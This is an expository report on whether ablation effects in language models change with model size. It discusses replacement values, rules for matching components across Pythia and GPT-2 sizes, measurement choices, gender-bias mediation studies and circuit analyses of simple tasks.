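# Do the Effects of Ablations Change with Model Size? Comparing Small, Medium and Large Language Models

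## What it means to apply the same ablation to models of different sizes

In neural network research, an ablation is an experiment in which the researcher disables one part of a trained model, runs the model on the same inputs as before and measures how the output changes. Neuroscientists reason similarly when an animal loses an ability after a lesion, taking the loss as evidence that the damaged tissue had a role in that ability. In a language model, an ablation can help show which parts contribute to a given capability, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift.

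Researchers have done much of the detailed work of this kind on small models, and it is not clear that the findings hold for large ones. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Successor Heads* that small models may be the best place to learn about large ones if networks of different sizes form the same internal representations. Otherwise, the field needs methods that work on large models directly. The question also matters in practice, because engineers compress models to make them cheaper to run, and compression damages some of the models' parts. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) warn that a small model's tolerance of such damage is not sufficient evidence that a larger one will tolerate it.

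The obvious experiment is to run the same ablation in a small model and a large one and compare the results. This is harder than it sounds, mostly because it is unclear what counts as the same ablation in models of different sizes.

### The parts and the models

The models in question are transformers. A transformer takes a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for coming next. In between lies a stack of layers. Each position in the text has its own running total of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds two things to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write this as

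$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m^{l}$ the output of its feed-forward block. After the last layer the model rescales the total and converts it into logits. Since the layers only ever add to the stream, one can work out how much of a given logit came from a given part.

An attention block consists of attention heads, each of which copies information from some positions in the text to others. For example, a head might copy a name from the start of a sentence to its end. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a model's neurons as the number of layers times the width of the feed-forward block, which gives about 1.8 million for a model with 32 billion parameters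 (Qwen2.5-32B) and 2.4 million for the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family. Researchers ablate heads, neurons and whole layers. Sometimes they remove only a direction, meaning that they subtract from the model's activations (the numbers inside it at run time) their component along that direction. A capability's substrate is the set of parts on which it causally depends.

A comparison across sizes should use a model family, a set of models with similar design and training that differ in their number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, comes in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Pythia comes in eight, from 70 million to 12 billion. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues built Pythia for comparisons across sizes and over the course of training, and they trained every model on the same data in the same order (*Pythia*, 2023).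 Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has seven sizes with openly available weights, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

Models in the same family can differ in shape as well as size. Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads (16 layers of 8), while the smaller Pythia-410M has 384 (24 layers of 16). Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B each have 336 query heads, though groups of these heads share keys and values, which Pythia heads do not. The size ratio between two models also depends on which parameters are counted. The largest Pythia model is about 170 times the size of the smallest going by their names, but about 600 times if one excludes the embedding and unembedding matrices, as Biderman and colleagues recommend for most analyses.

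A checkpoint is a saved set of a model's weights. People use the term both for the released model of a given size and for a snapshot from the middle of training. Pythia offers 154 snapshots for every size, and *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) follows the Pythia models through twenty of them, from step 0 to the last, step 143,000. Comparing snapshots can show how a model learns, but it can't replace comparing sizes, since Pythia-1B has the same 128 heads at step 1,000 as at the end. In this report, "checkpoint" means the final weights for a given size unless a training step is given.

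### Three separate questions

A claim that some capability "scales" may rest on the answer to any of three easily confused questions: whether the capability grows with model size, whether the same kinds of parts carry it in small and large models, and whether removing those parts does more or less harm in a large model. The first can be answered by testing intact models, without an ablation. The second requires some test of what each part does. Only the third is directly about the size of an ablation's effect.

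The effect of an ablation can change with model size even when the measured capability does not, as Gupta and colleagues found with indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model reads "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, which is the score for the right name minus the score for the wrong one. Across six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy is at least 99% at every size, and the average logit difference lies between 3.95 and 5.05 with no clear trend, so by this test the capability does not grow. All six models have heads that attend to the right name and raise its score, so the substrate is at least similar in kind. But comparable damage to those heads removes much more of the logit difference in the largest models than in the smallest. Accuracy alone would not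 reveal this difference, and a reader who saw only the ablations might think that the capability itself changes with size.

### Measuring one ablation

Write $y_M(x)$ for the measured behaviour of model $M$ on input $x$, for instance its logit difference, and $y_{M\setminus A}(x)$ for the same measure with part $A$ ablated. Over $n$ inputs, the ablation effect is the average drop:

$$E_M(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_M(x_i) - y_{M\setminus A}(x_i)\,\right]$$

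A positive value means harm. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the other order, so that harm comes out negative; it is only a convention, but one to check before setting two papers' numbers side by side. For a small model $S$ and a large model $L$, the size contrast is the difference between two such effects:

$$C = E_L(A_L) - E_S(A_S)$$

If $C$ is positive, the larger model loses more. (A value near zero does not by itself establish that the two models respond alike, which takes an equivalence test, a test of whether the difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.)

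The backslash in the first formula stands for removing a part of the transformer, but later layers take that part's output as their input, so the researcher has to choose something to replace it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the part's average output over a set of prompts, and resampling ablation with the output that the same part produced on some other prompt.

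The measured effect of an ablation can depend heavily on what replaces the head's output, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that on the prompt about Mary and John a model's logit difference is 4.0, to which head A contributes 2.0, head B 0.5 and everything else 1.5. The example ignores the final rescaling, which in a real model keeps the contributions from adding up so neatly. Setting head A to zero lowers the logit difference by 2.0. Head A's average output over many prompts with various names favours neither Mary nor John by much. If that average contributes 0.2, mean ablation lowers the difference by 1.8. Resampling from a prompt where John is the right answer makes head A contribute −2.0, which lowers the difference by 4.0. Half of that loss comes from removing true information about Mary, and half from adding false information about John. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation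 for interpretability*, call these two effects deletion and spoofing.

None of the replacement values is neutral. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean only "slightly more principled" than zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every prompt is an English sentence about two people and a gift, the information that the text is English survives the ablation.

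In practice, the choice of replacement makes a large difference. For each head and feed-forward block of the smallest GPT-2, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm on the IOI task. For the median part, the harm from that best constant was 11% of the harm from zero ablation, 18% of the harm from resampling and 33% of the harm from mean ablation. Most of the harm that the common methods measured was therefore spoofing. A comparison of sizes must at least use the same replacement rule in both models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model, lists the replacement value among the choices that researchers often leave implicit. Using the same rule still doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because zero might be close to what a head normally puts out in one model and far from it in another.

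All the losses in the example are direct effects. A direct effect is what the output loses if every other part keeps its value from the intact run. In an actual ablation, the other parts can change. Suppose head B is in a later layer, takes head A's output as part of its input, and raises its own contribution from 0.5 to 1.7 when head A is set to zero. The logit difference then falls from 4.0 to 3.2. The direct effect of the ablation is still 2.0, but the total effect, which includes changes in the other parts, is 0.8.

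Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain the difference between total and direct effects with an example from medicine. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin also acts on the disease. The drug's total effect includes the effect of the aspirin, while its direct effect does not. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. A small ablation effect may therefore mean that the part did little, or that it did a lot but other parts compensated for its absence. The amount of compensation may depend on the size of the model.

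### Which parts count as the same

The second formula also involves an unstated choice about how to pair $A_L$ with $A_S$. Ablating the same position in both models, such as layer 5, head 3, does not target corresponding components. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary because the layer adds up their outputs. Which head performs which function depends on the training run, and a second run at the same size with a new training seed (a new random starting point and data order) would presumably distribute the functions differently. Layer numbers carry a little more information, but layer 5 is almost halfway up a 12-layer model and near the bottom of a 32-layer one.

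*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists the five strongest induction heads in each of several models. These heads continue repeated patterns. If "A B" came earlier in the text and "A" has just come again, they attend to the token after the first "A" and raise the score of "B". The lists for Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B have no address in common. In Pythia-160M the heads are 6 and 10 of layer 4, 0 and 6 of layer 5, and 2 of layer 8. In Pythia-2.8B they are 11 of layer 3, 1 and 5 of layer 5, 2 of layer 6, and 24 of layer 13. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, found something similar for IOI. The head whose removal does the most harm is in layer 8 of Pythia-160M, layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. A few components can be matched by position. Every transformer has a first feed-forward block, for example, and *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces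 the output of that block in five sizes of Pythia.

For everything else the researcher needs a matching rule, a rule that settles when two ablations count as the same. Four are in use.

One can match heads by function, by running the same test on every head in every model and selecting those that pass. Gould and colleagues did this for successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "two" into "three". A head qualifies if it ranks the correct successor highest for more than half of the items in a fixed list. Such heads appear in models from 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. The selected heads do the same thing in every model, as far as the test can detect, but their number and how much each contributes can vary between models.

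One option is to remove the same number of heads from each model, say the ten most important. This is simple to do and report, but ten heads are 8% of all the heads in Pythia-1B and less than 1% of those in Pythia-12B. Gupta and colleagues also found that the ten top-ranked heads directly contribute between 1.3 and 3.7 logits, depending on the model.

Matching by share means removing the same fraction of each model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) does this with fractions between 1% and 20% of the heads, in models of 360 million, 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters. This approach makes most sense when the components that implement a capability make up a roughly constant fraction of the model, which may be true of IOI in Pythia. The head counts below come from Gupta and colleagues, who used the same functional test at every size, and the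 percentages are those counts divided by the total number of heads in each model.

| Pythia model | All heads | Heads that pass the test | Share of all heads | Ten heads as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 384 | 98 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 1B | 128 | 27 | 21% | 7.8% |
| 1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% | 2.6% |
| 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% | 1.0% |
| 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% | 1.0% |
| 12B | 1,440 | 389 | 27% | 0.7% |

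The number of qualifying heads grows fourteenfold between 1B and 12B, while their share barely changes. The test is lenient (a head needs an average score of only 0.1 out of 1), so a stricter test might give a different result.

The last option is to match by damage. Gupta and colleagues work down the ranking of heads in each model until the heads removed had directly contributed the same amount, for example 0.5 logits, and then measure how far the output actually falls. The direct damage is therefore the same in every model, but the total effect can differ. Venkatesh instead fixes the total effect, at 80% of the original score, and counts how many heads it takes to get there. For IOI, the count is five, two and three in the three Pythia models, from smallest to largest. This method makes the difference in total effect between sizes zero or close to it by construction, so any difference between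 the sizes has to appear in the count.

These rules can disagree about the direction of an effect. Suppose a small model has 100 heads, of which the ten best contribute 0.2 logits each to some task, and a large model has 1,000 heads, of which the hundred best contribute 0.03 each. Both start from a logit difference of 4.0, and the remaining components don't compensate for removed heads. If the best ten heads are removed from each, the small model loses 2.0 logits and the large one loses 0.3, a size contrast of −1.7 that makes the large model look sturdier. If the best 10% are removed instead, the small model still loses 2.0 but the large one loses 3.0, a contrast of +1.0 that makes the large model look more fragile. Matching by damage does not resolve the disagreement. Removing six heads from the small model or forty from the large one causes a loss of 1.2 logits, so the capability is more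 spread out in the large model by count but more concentrated by share (4% of heads against 6%).

I don't think any of the four rules is the right one in general.

 

The
best way to match ablations across model sizes depends on the question. A study of what an attacker or an accident could do by knocking out a few heads should match them by number. Matching by share fits better for compression, which affects a fraction of the whole model, and matching by damage fits better for testing how well a network compensates for a given amount of damage. Any study that reports a trend with size must state which rule it used.

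The same problem affects the control, the random set of parts that a researcher removes to check that the chosen parts are special. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removes a group of 443 heads, which destroys 97.1% of the model's gain on repeated text. Removing 443 random heads from outside the group destroys 2.9%. Removing a random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the group destroys 90.5%. That would suggest the group isn't special if the random set didn't share 222 heads with it. Some overlap is unavoidable because the group contains more than half of the heads in 17 layers, which leaves too few other heads in those layers to match it.

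### Logits or percentages

Even when researchers have matched the parts and agreed on the replacement value, which model appears more affected can depend on whether they measure the change in absolute or percentage terms. Venkatesh ablated the single most important head for IOI in each of three Qwen2.5 models. The logit difference fell from 0.389 to −0.146 in the 0.5B model and from 0.791 to 0.082 in the 7B model. The drop was larger in the 7B model in logits (0.709 against 0.535) but smaller as a percentage of the starting value (89.6% against 137.5%).

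Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so a given loss in logits divides the odds on the right name by the same factor in any model. Losing 0.709 divides them by about 2.0, and losing 0.535 divides them by about 1.7. The percentage measures how much of the model's original preference for the right name is removed by ablating the head. A figure above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name after the ablation, as the 0.5B model does.

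Proportional changes can be very large when the baseline is small. Vig and colleagues define their effects as proportional changes. In their worked example, which changes the prompt and ablates nothing, the probability of "he" divided by that of "she" rises from 0.14 after "The nurse said that" to 13.1 after "The man said that". The effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. For a model whose ratio rose from 0.5 to 13.1, the effect would be about 25. When models have similar baselines, as the six Pythia models of Gupta and colleagues do, the choice between proportional and absolute change can affect the comparison much less.

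Accuracy distorts the comparison in a different way, because it depends only on which of the two names has the higher score. If an ablation reduces one model's logit difference from 4.0 to 1.0, the model still counts as correct, but if it reduces another model's from 0.4 to -0.1, that model gets the answer wrong.

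## Gender bias in GPT-2 from its smallest to its largest version

In 2020, Vig and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 responsible for its gender bias, and made an early comparison of one intervention across the sizes of a model family. GPT-2's largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, now counts as a small model, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest. The method is still in use, and comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The results also show how much a size trend can depend on the dataset and the measure.

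### Replacing "nurse" with "man"

Vig and colleagues give the model a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Their measure of bias on a prompt $u$ is a ratio:

$$y(u) = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical word} \mid u)}{p(\text{stereotypical word} \mid u)}$$

For a nurse, this is the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means that the model follows the stereotype. They then replace "nurse" with "man" and measure the ratio again. (For "doctor" they insert "woman" and turn the ratio over.) The total effect of changing the word is the proportional change:

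$$TE = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

In the worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", and 31.5% and 2.4% after "The man said that". The total effect is about 92.6 if the two ratios are first rounded to 0.14 and 13.1, and 93.8 if they are not, so rounding a small denominator even to two decimal places changes the result.

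Up to this point nobody has touched the inside of the model. To find out what a neuron contributes, the researchers record its value on the "man" prompt, then run the "nurse" prompt with the neuron set to that value. The resulting proportional change in $y$ is the neuron's indirect effect:

$$NIE(z) = \frac{y_{\text{nurse},\; z \leftarrow \text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1$$

The direct effect comes from the opposite experiment, in which the prompt changes to "man" but the neuron keeps its "nurse" value. Measuring an indirect effect is a kind of resampling ablation in which the replacement value always comes from one chosen prompt.

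The experiments on attention heads used Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences that, like the Winograd schema, test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which can continue with "was caring", where "she" is the nurse, or "was screaming", where "she" is the farmer. Here the intervention changes "she" to "he", and the replaced values are a head's attention weights, which set how strongly the pronoun attends to each earlier word.

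### Total effects on three datasets

The study covers the four sizes of GPT-2 and a distilled model, a compressed copy trained to imitate a larger one, which is not quite a fifth size of the same family. These are the average total effects:

| Model | Attention heads | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 144 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| Distilled | 72 | 0.118 | 0.081 | 130.9 |
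| Small | 144 | 0.249 | 0.103 | 112.3 |
| Medium | 384 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 115.9 |
| Large | 720 | 0.751 | 0.364 | 96.9 |
| XL | 1,200 | 1.049 | 0.342 | 225.2 |

On the two Winograd-style sets, the effect mostly grows with size. Vig and colleagues describe it as saturating at large and XL. That description fits Winogender better than Winobias, where the effect is 40% higher in XL than in large. On the professions set (2,873 prompts like the one about the nurse), the effect does not follow size well. Large has the smallest effect of the five trained models, and XL has by far the biggest.

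The untrained model is a control. On the professions set, its effect is about a thousandth of the trained model's, so training must produce nearly all of the effect. The evidence is weaker on Winogender, where the untrained model reaches more than half the score of the distilled one. This is presumably partly because, for the main results on the Winograd-style sets, the researchers dropped every sentence with a negative effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive effect. The remaining sentences would have a positive average effect even if the effects were pure noise.

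The filter also means that the models are scored on different sentences, 61 of the 160 in Winobias for the distilled model and 101 for XL. Vig and colleagues published the unfiltered results too, and the trend survives in them. The number of sentences that pass is informative in its own right. Since these are three quarters of the sentences with a positive effect, one can work back to how many of the 160 had one:

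| Model | Sentences kept | Implied share with a positive effect | Unfiltered total effect | Log-based effect (filtered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 61 | 51% | 0.012 | 0.105 |
| Small | 87 | 73% | 0.115 | 0.183 |
| Medium | 99 | 83% | 0.474 | 0.409 |
| Large | 94 | 78% | 0.427 | 0.383 |
| XL | 101 | 84% | 0.660 | 0.446 |

The distilled model leans towards the stereotype on about half of the sentences, and the models from medium upwards do so on roughly four in five. That share depends only on the direction of each effect, so a few very large ratios can't distort it.

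### Do larger models absorb more bias?

The shorter conference version, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), suggests that larger models "potentially absorb more bias from the underlying training data". A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) asked why the professions set did not follow the same trend as the other two.

Part of the answer is probably that the total effect on the professions set mixes bias with ordinary English usage. The denominator reflects the model's preference between "he" and "she" after "nurse", which is the bias, while the numerator reflects how strongly it prefers "he" after "man", which is ordinary usage. A model with no preference after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 12.1 if "he" were 13.1 times as likely as "she" after "man". If a larger model raised that ratio to 50, its total effect would be 49, still without any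 bias about nurses. In a check of the templates by Vig and colleagues, the ratio after "man" ranged from 3.0 to 55.4, depending on the rest of the sentence. The Winograd-style sets avoid this problem, because changing "she" to "he" should make no difference to an unbiased model.

The professions set also suffers more from the use of a ratio. Because the logit difference between "he" and "she" is the logarithm of that ratio, a change of word that moves it by $\Delta$ gives

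$$TE = e^{\Delta} - 1$$

For the nurse, $\Delta$ is about 4.5. An average of exponentials depends mostly on its largest values, which tend to come from the prompts with the smallest denominators. Suppose that model A shifts by 4 logits on each of ten prompts, while model B shifts by 3 on nine of them and by 7.5 on the tenth. Model B looks almost four times as biased by the ratio, with an average total effect of 198 against 54 for A, but slightly less biased by the logarithm, with an average shift of 3.45 against 4.

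Vig and colleagues chose a proportional measure to control for the large variation in $y$ between prompts. Logarithms would also have done that, without giving so much weight to a few prompts. On Winobias, where the effects are small, the choice changes the size of the trend but not its direction. XL scores nine times as high as the distilled model by the ratio and four times as high by the log-based measure in the table above. The choice could matter more on the professions set. The logarithm of one plus the average effect is 4.6 for large and 5.4 for XL, a much smaller gap than 97 against 225, but the same few prompts still dominate the average inside that logarithm. A fair comparison needs the average of the logarithms, and the published tables give log-based results by size only for the Winograd-style sets.

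The professions average also combines two groups that behave differently. In the group labelled female, the effect declines from 155 in the distilled model to 107 in large and then jumps to 255 in XL. In the group labelled male, it leaps from 15 in small to 95 in medium and falls back to 49 in large. (The labels may be the wrong way round. The overall averages put roughly 82% of the weight on the group labelled female, while the paper's word list consists mostly of male professions.)

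Results from other model families make the claim even harder to generalize. Vig and colleagues also tested RoBERTa, which fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. On the professions set, the effect falls from 29.6 in the base model to 1.8 in the large one. On Winobias, it rises from 0.399 to 0.994 when the input includes the special markers that open and close a text, but falls from 0.812 to 0.402 without them.

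Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, tested the same two sizes of RoBERTa with a different prompt, "[blank] worked as a/an [occupation]", and a score based on log probabilities. By that score, the larger RoBERTa was more biased. They also tested RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 models that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using Winogender sentences recast in that form. Within each family, larger models were less likely to change their answer when only the pronoun's gender changed, but a larger share of their mistakes followed the stereotype. In DeBERTa, that share rose from 17% in the smallest model to 41% in the largest.

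Overall, the larger GPT-2 models respond more consistently to stereotypes when they have to work out whom a pronoun refers to. It is less clear whether they are more biased, since a model that cannot connect "she" to either person in the sentence cannot show a stereotype. The trend could come from better reading comprehension rather than more bias, and the professions results don't show which explanation is right.

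### Where the effect sits at each size

In GPT-2 small, replacing the attention weights of ten heads changes the Winobias ratio as much as replacing those of all 144. The first six heads the search picked are in layers 4 and 5 of 12. Vig and colleagues found the strongest heads around the middle of the other models too, although XL's top three are in layers 16 and 17 of 48, closer to a third of the way up. Matching the effect of all heads takes about 4 heads in the distilled model (6%), 10 in small (7%), 31 in medium (8%) and 43 in large (6%). The share of heads needed stays nearly constant while the number grows about tenfold, much as it does for the heads that handle indirect objects in Pythia.

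At every size, the neurons with the strongest effects are in the word embeddings and the first layer. In GPT-2 small, replacing 4% of the neurons is enough to match the effect of replacing them all. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) attributes this figure to GPT-2 as a whole, but it comes from the small model.

One result about neurons appears to change with model size. The effects of replacing each neuron separately sum to 6.8 in the distilled model and 2.9 in XL, while replacing all neurons at once has effects of 130.9 and 225.2, respectively. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another's effects, but the exponential scale could produce much of this gap without any interaction. If replacing each of ten neurons adds 0.45 to the logit difference, each replacement alone has an effect of 0.57, and the ten effects sum to 5.7. Replacing all ten together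 adds 4.5 to the logit difference and has an effect of 89. For attention heads, whose effects are small enough that the exponential hardly matters, the sum and the joint effect differ by at most 11.3%.

### The same method applied to grammar

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the method to subject-verb agreement, a task with a right answer. After "The athlete", for example, a model should prefer "confuses" to "confuse". The intervention changes the subject from singular to plural or vice versa, and $y$ is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. They wrote 300 prompts for each of several sentence structures and tested the same five GPT-2 models.

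Total effects did not rise with model size, although the researchers expected them to because larger models choose the right form more often. When the verb directly follows the subject, the effects range from about 1,000 to 5,000 depending on the model. With one or two adverbs in between ("The father openly and deliberately avoids"), the distilled and small models have the largest effects. When another noun intervenes ("The mother behind the cars approves"), the medium model usually has the largest effects. Untrained models have effects close to zero throughout.

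This does not contradict the bias results as directly as it might seem to, because the total effect has a different meaning here. Swapping the subject's number turns the ratio upside down, so

$$TE = \frac{1}{y_{\text{singular}} \cdot y_{\text{plural}}} - 1$$

and the logarithm of $1 + TE$ is the sum of two logit differences, one for the singular subject and one for the plural. The measure captures how confident the model is in correct grammar. A model can be right more often without being right by a wider margin, which is how Finlayson and colleagues read their results. The exponential matters here as well. An effect of 5,000 sounds far larger than one of 1,000, but the difference is 1.6 logits on a total of about 7 to 8.5.

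Size made more of a difference inside the models. In each layer, Finlayson and colleagues took the 5% of neurons with the largest indirect effects. The peak effect was lower in every larger model and the effects were spread over more layers, but the shape stayed similar. When the verb directly follows the subject, the effects keep growing towards the top of the network. When anything separates the two, the effects peak once at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers. They infer that the mechanism is similar at all sizes but more distributed in the larger models. Some of that spreading follows from the models' dimensions. The top 5% of a layer is 38 neurons in GPT-2 small and 80 in XL, and XL has four times as many layers, so each neuron would contribute less even if the same share of the network were involved.

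The results for attention heads were less clear. In GPT-2 small, replacing a head's attention weights with those from the sentence with the other subject produced effects with no consistent pattern, which the authors suspect are noise. Setting heads to zero produced consistent effects, the largest from head 10 of the bottom layer. The choice of replacement value therefore matters even within one model, and it would affect any comparison of these heads across model sizes.

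### Later tests of the GPT-2 results

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, used the same five GPT-2 models and the same ratio, and added two newer models. Their algorithm searches for the set of heads with the largest joint effect, and they compared models with the same share of heads replaced. With 10% of heads replaced, the effects on Winobias are 0.016 in the distilled model, 0.109 in small, 0.381 in medium, 0.356 in large and 0.546 in XL. The pattern matches the earlier one, including the dip at large, but the models and sentences are the same, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Size predicts little outside the GPT-2 family. Qwen3-1.7B is slightly bigger than GPT-2 XL but scores 0.090, below GPT-2 small, while Llama-3.2-1B is smaller than XL and scores 0.752.

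Their neuron results show how large the ratio can get when an algorithm tries to maximise it. With up to 15% of neurons replaced on the professions set, the effect reaches 2,308 in the distilled model and 660 billion in XL, even though replacing every neuron in XL gives only 225. Taken at face value, the larger model is almost 300 million times as sensitive. The natural logarithms of the two effects are 7.7 and 27.2. The best of 1,000 randomly chosen sets scores about 3 in both models. Yan and colleagues note that the measure has no upper bound, so their algorithm uses a transformed version of it.

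*Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) traces bias in GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J to feed-forward blocks in early layers, acting on the occupation word, and to attention in late layers, acting on the last word. The early feed-forward blocks agree with the 2020 neuron results, whereas the late attention differs from the middle-layer heads that Vig and colleagues found with other sentences. Both effects are stronger in GPT-J, but it comes from a different model family, so size is only one possible reason.

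The direction of the bias may also have changed since GPT-2. Gadhia (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked OLMo 3 models to write stories about people described only by occupation and education. The models overrepresented women relative to the United States workforce, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. The 2020 ratio uses older ratings to decide which pronoun is stereotypical for each profession, and a current model may favor the other pronoun for some professions.

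## The circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models

The GPT-2 studies measured how much heads and neurons contribute at each size, but not how they work together, which could differ even between models with the same ability. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced which parts of Pythia models pass information to which others on four simple tasks. On IOI, the task they studied most closely, they found much the same sequence of steps in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads that carry out those steps differ from model to model, and larger models tend to use more of them.

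### Finding a circuit

A transformer can be viewed as a network whose nodes are its attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Every node adds its output to the residual stream, where any node in a later layer can read it. Each such connection is an edge. A circuit for a task is the smallest set of nodes and edges that preserves the model's behaviour on the task when the researcher disables everything else.

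Disabling an edge here means resampling its value from one chosen prompt. For "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt but uses the values from the corrupted run for every edge outside the circuit. If the model still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", the circuit is faithful. A circuit often contains less than 5% of a model's edges, so this test ablates nearly the whole model.

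Testing edges one at a time would take too long. Pythia-160M has 156 nodes and about 12,000 pairs of nodes, while Pythia-2.8B has 1,056 nodes and over half a million pairs. Tigges and colleagues therefore used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effect of corrupting every edge from a fixed number of runs. Suppose node $u$ outputs $z_u$ on the original prompt and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one. The score of the edge from $u$ to a later node $v$ is

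$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{v} L_k$$

where $\nabla_v L_k$ is the gradient of the loss (a measure of how badly the model does the task) with respect to the input of $v$, taken at the $k$-th of $m$ points between the corrupted and the original input. The first factor measures how much the signal along the edge changes, and the second how sensitive the loss is to what $v$ receives. Averaging over several points helps because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even where a large change would matter.

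The researchers then ranked the edges by the absolute value of their scores and searched for the smallest number of top edges that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance. They first searched between one edge and 5% of the model's edges. Of the matching rules, this is closest to matching by damage, because ablating everything outside the circuit lowers each model's performance by at most a fifth. Any difference between model sizes must therefore be in how large the circuit is or what it contains.

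A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. If a model reaches the right name by two routes, either of which would do on its own, a circuit with only one of them passes the test. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, who worked out the original IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, therefore also tested for completeness. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ with performance measure $F$, they asked whether

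$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

stays small whichever set of nodes $K$ one removes from both. Tigges and colleagues note that researchers seldom run this test because it is complicated and expensive. It also has problems of its own. When $K$ is empty, it becomes the faithfulness test, so a bad completeness score does not reveal which of the two properties a circuit lacks, as *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out. The gap matters for comparisons of size, because the 80% rule could miss more in large models if they have more spare routes.

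### Four tasks that small models can do

| Task | Prompt | Preferred answer | Change in the corrupted prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" | Second "John" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" | "Paul" becomes "Mary" | 70 |
| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 to 99 over 00 to 32 | "1732" becomes "1701" | 200 |
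| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" | "keys" becomes "key" | 200 |

Tigges and colleagues measured performance on IOI and gendered pronouns by the logit difference. The other two tasks have several right answers, so for those they used the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. The 80% rule means something different on the two scales. If a model had only two possible answers and a logit difference of 4.0, keeping 80% of the logit difference would leave 3.2, but keeping 80% of the probability difference would leave a logit difference of about 2.0. It is therefore safer to compare circuit sizes between models on the same task than between tasks.

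The behavioural tests covered seven model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but the search for circuits stopped at 2.8 billion because of cost. The researchers repeated the search at all 154 training snapshots of each model, which span about 300 billion tokens of text.

By the end of training, every model except the smallest reaches about the same performance on each task. Beyond a certain size, larger models don't learn the tasks any sooner. The 410M to 2.8B models learn IOI fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models have learning curves more like that of Pythia-160M.

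The heads involved also appear at similar times. In most models, induction heads form soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, form between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Tigges and colleagues suggest a limit on how fast these heads form may explain why large models don't learn IOI sooner. They also connect the similar timing to a theory that models learn tasks in order of their frequency in training. Every Pythia model saw the same data, so the theory would predict a similar order at every size.

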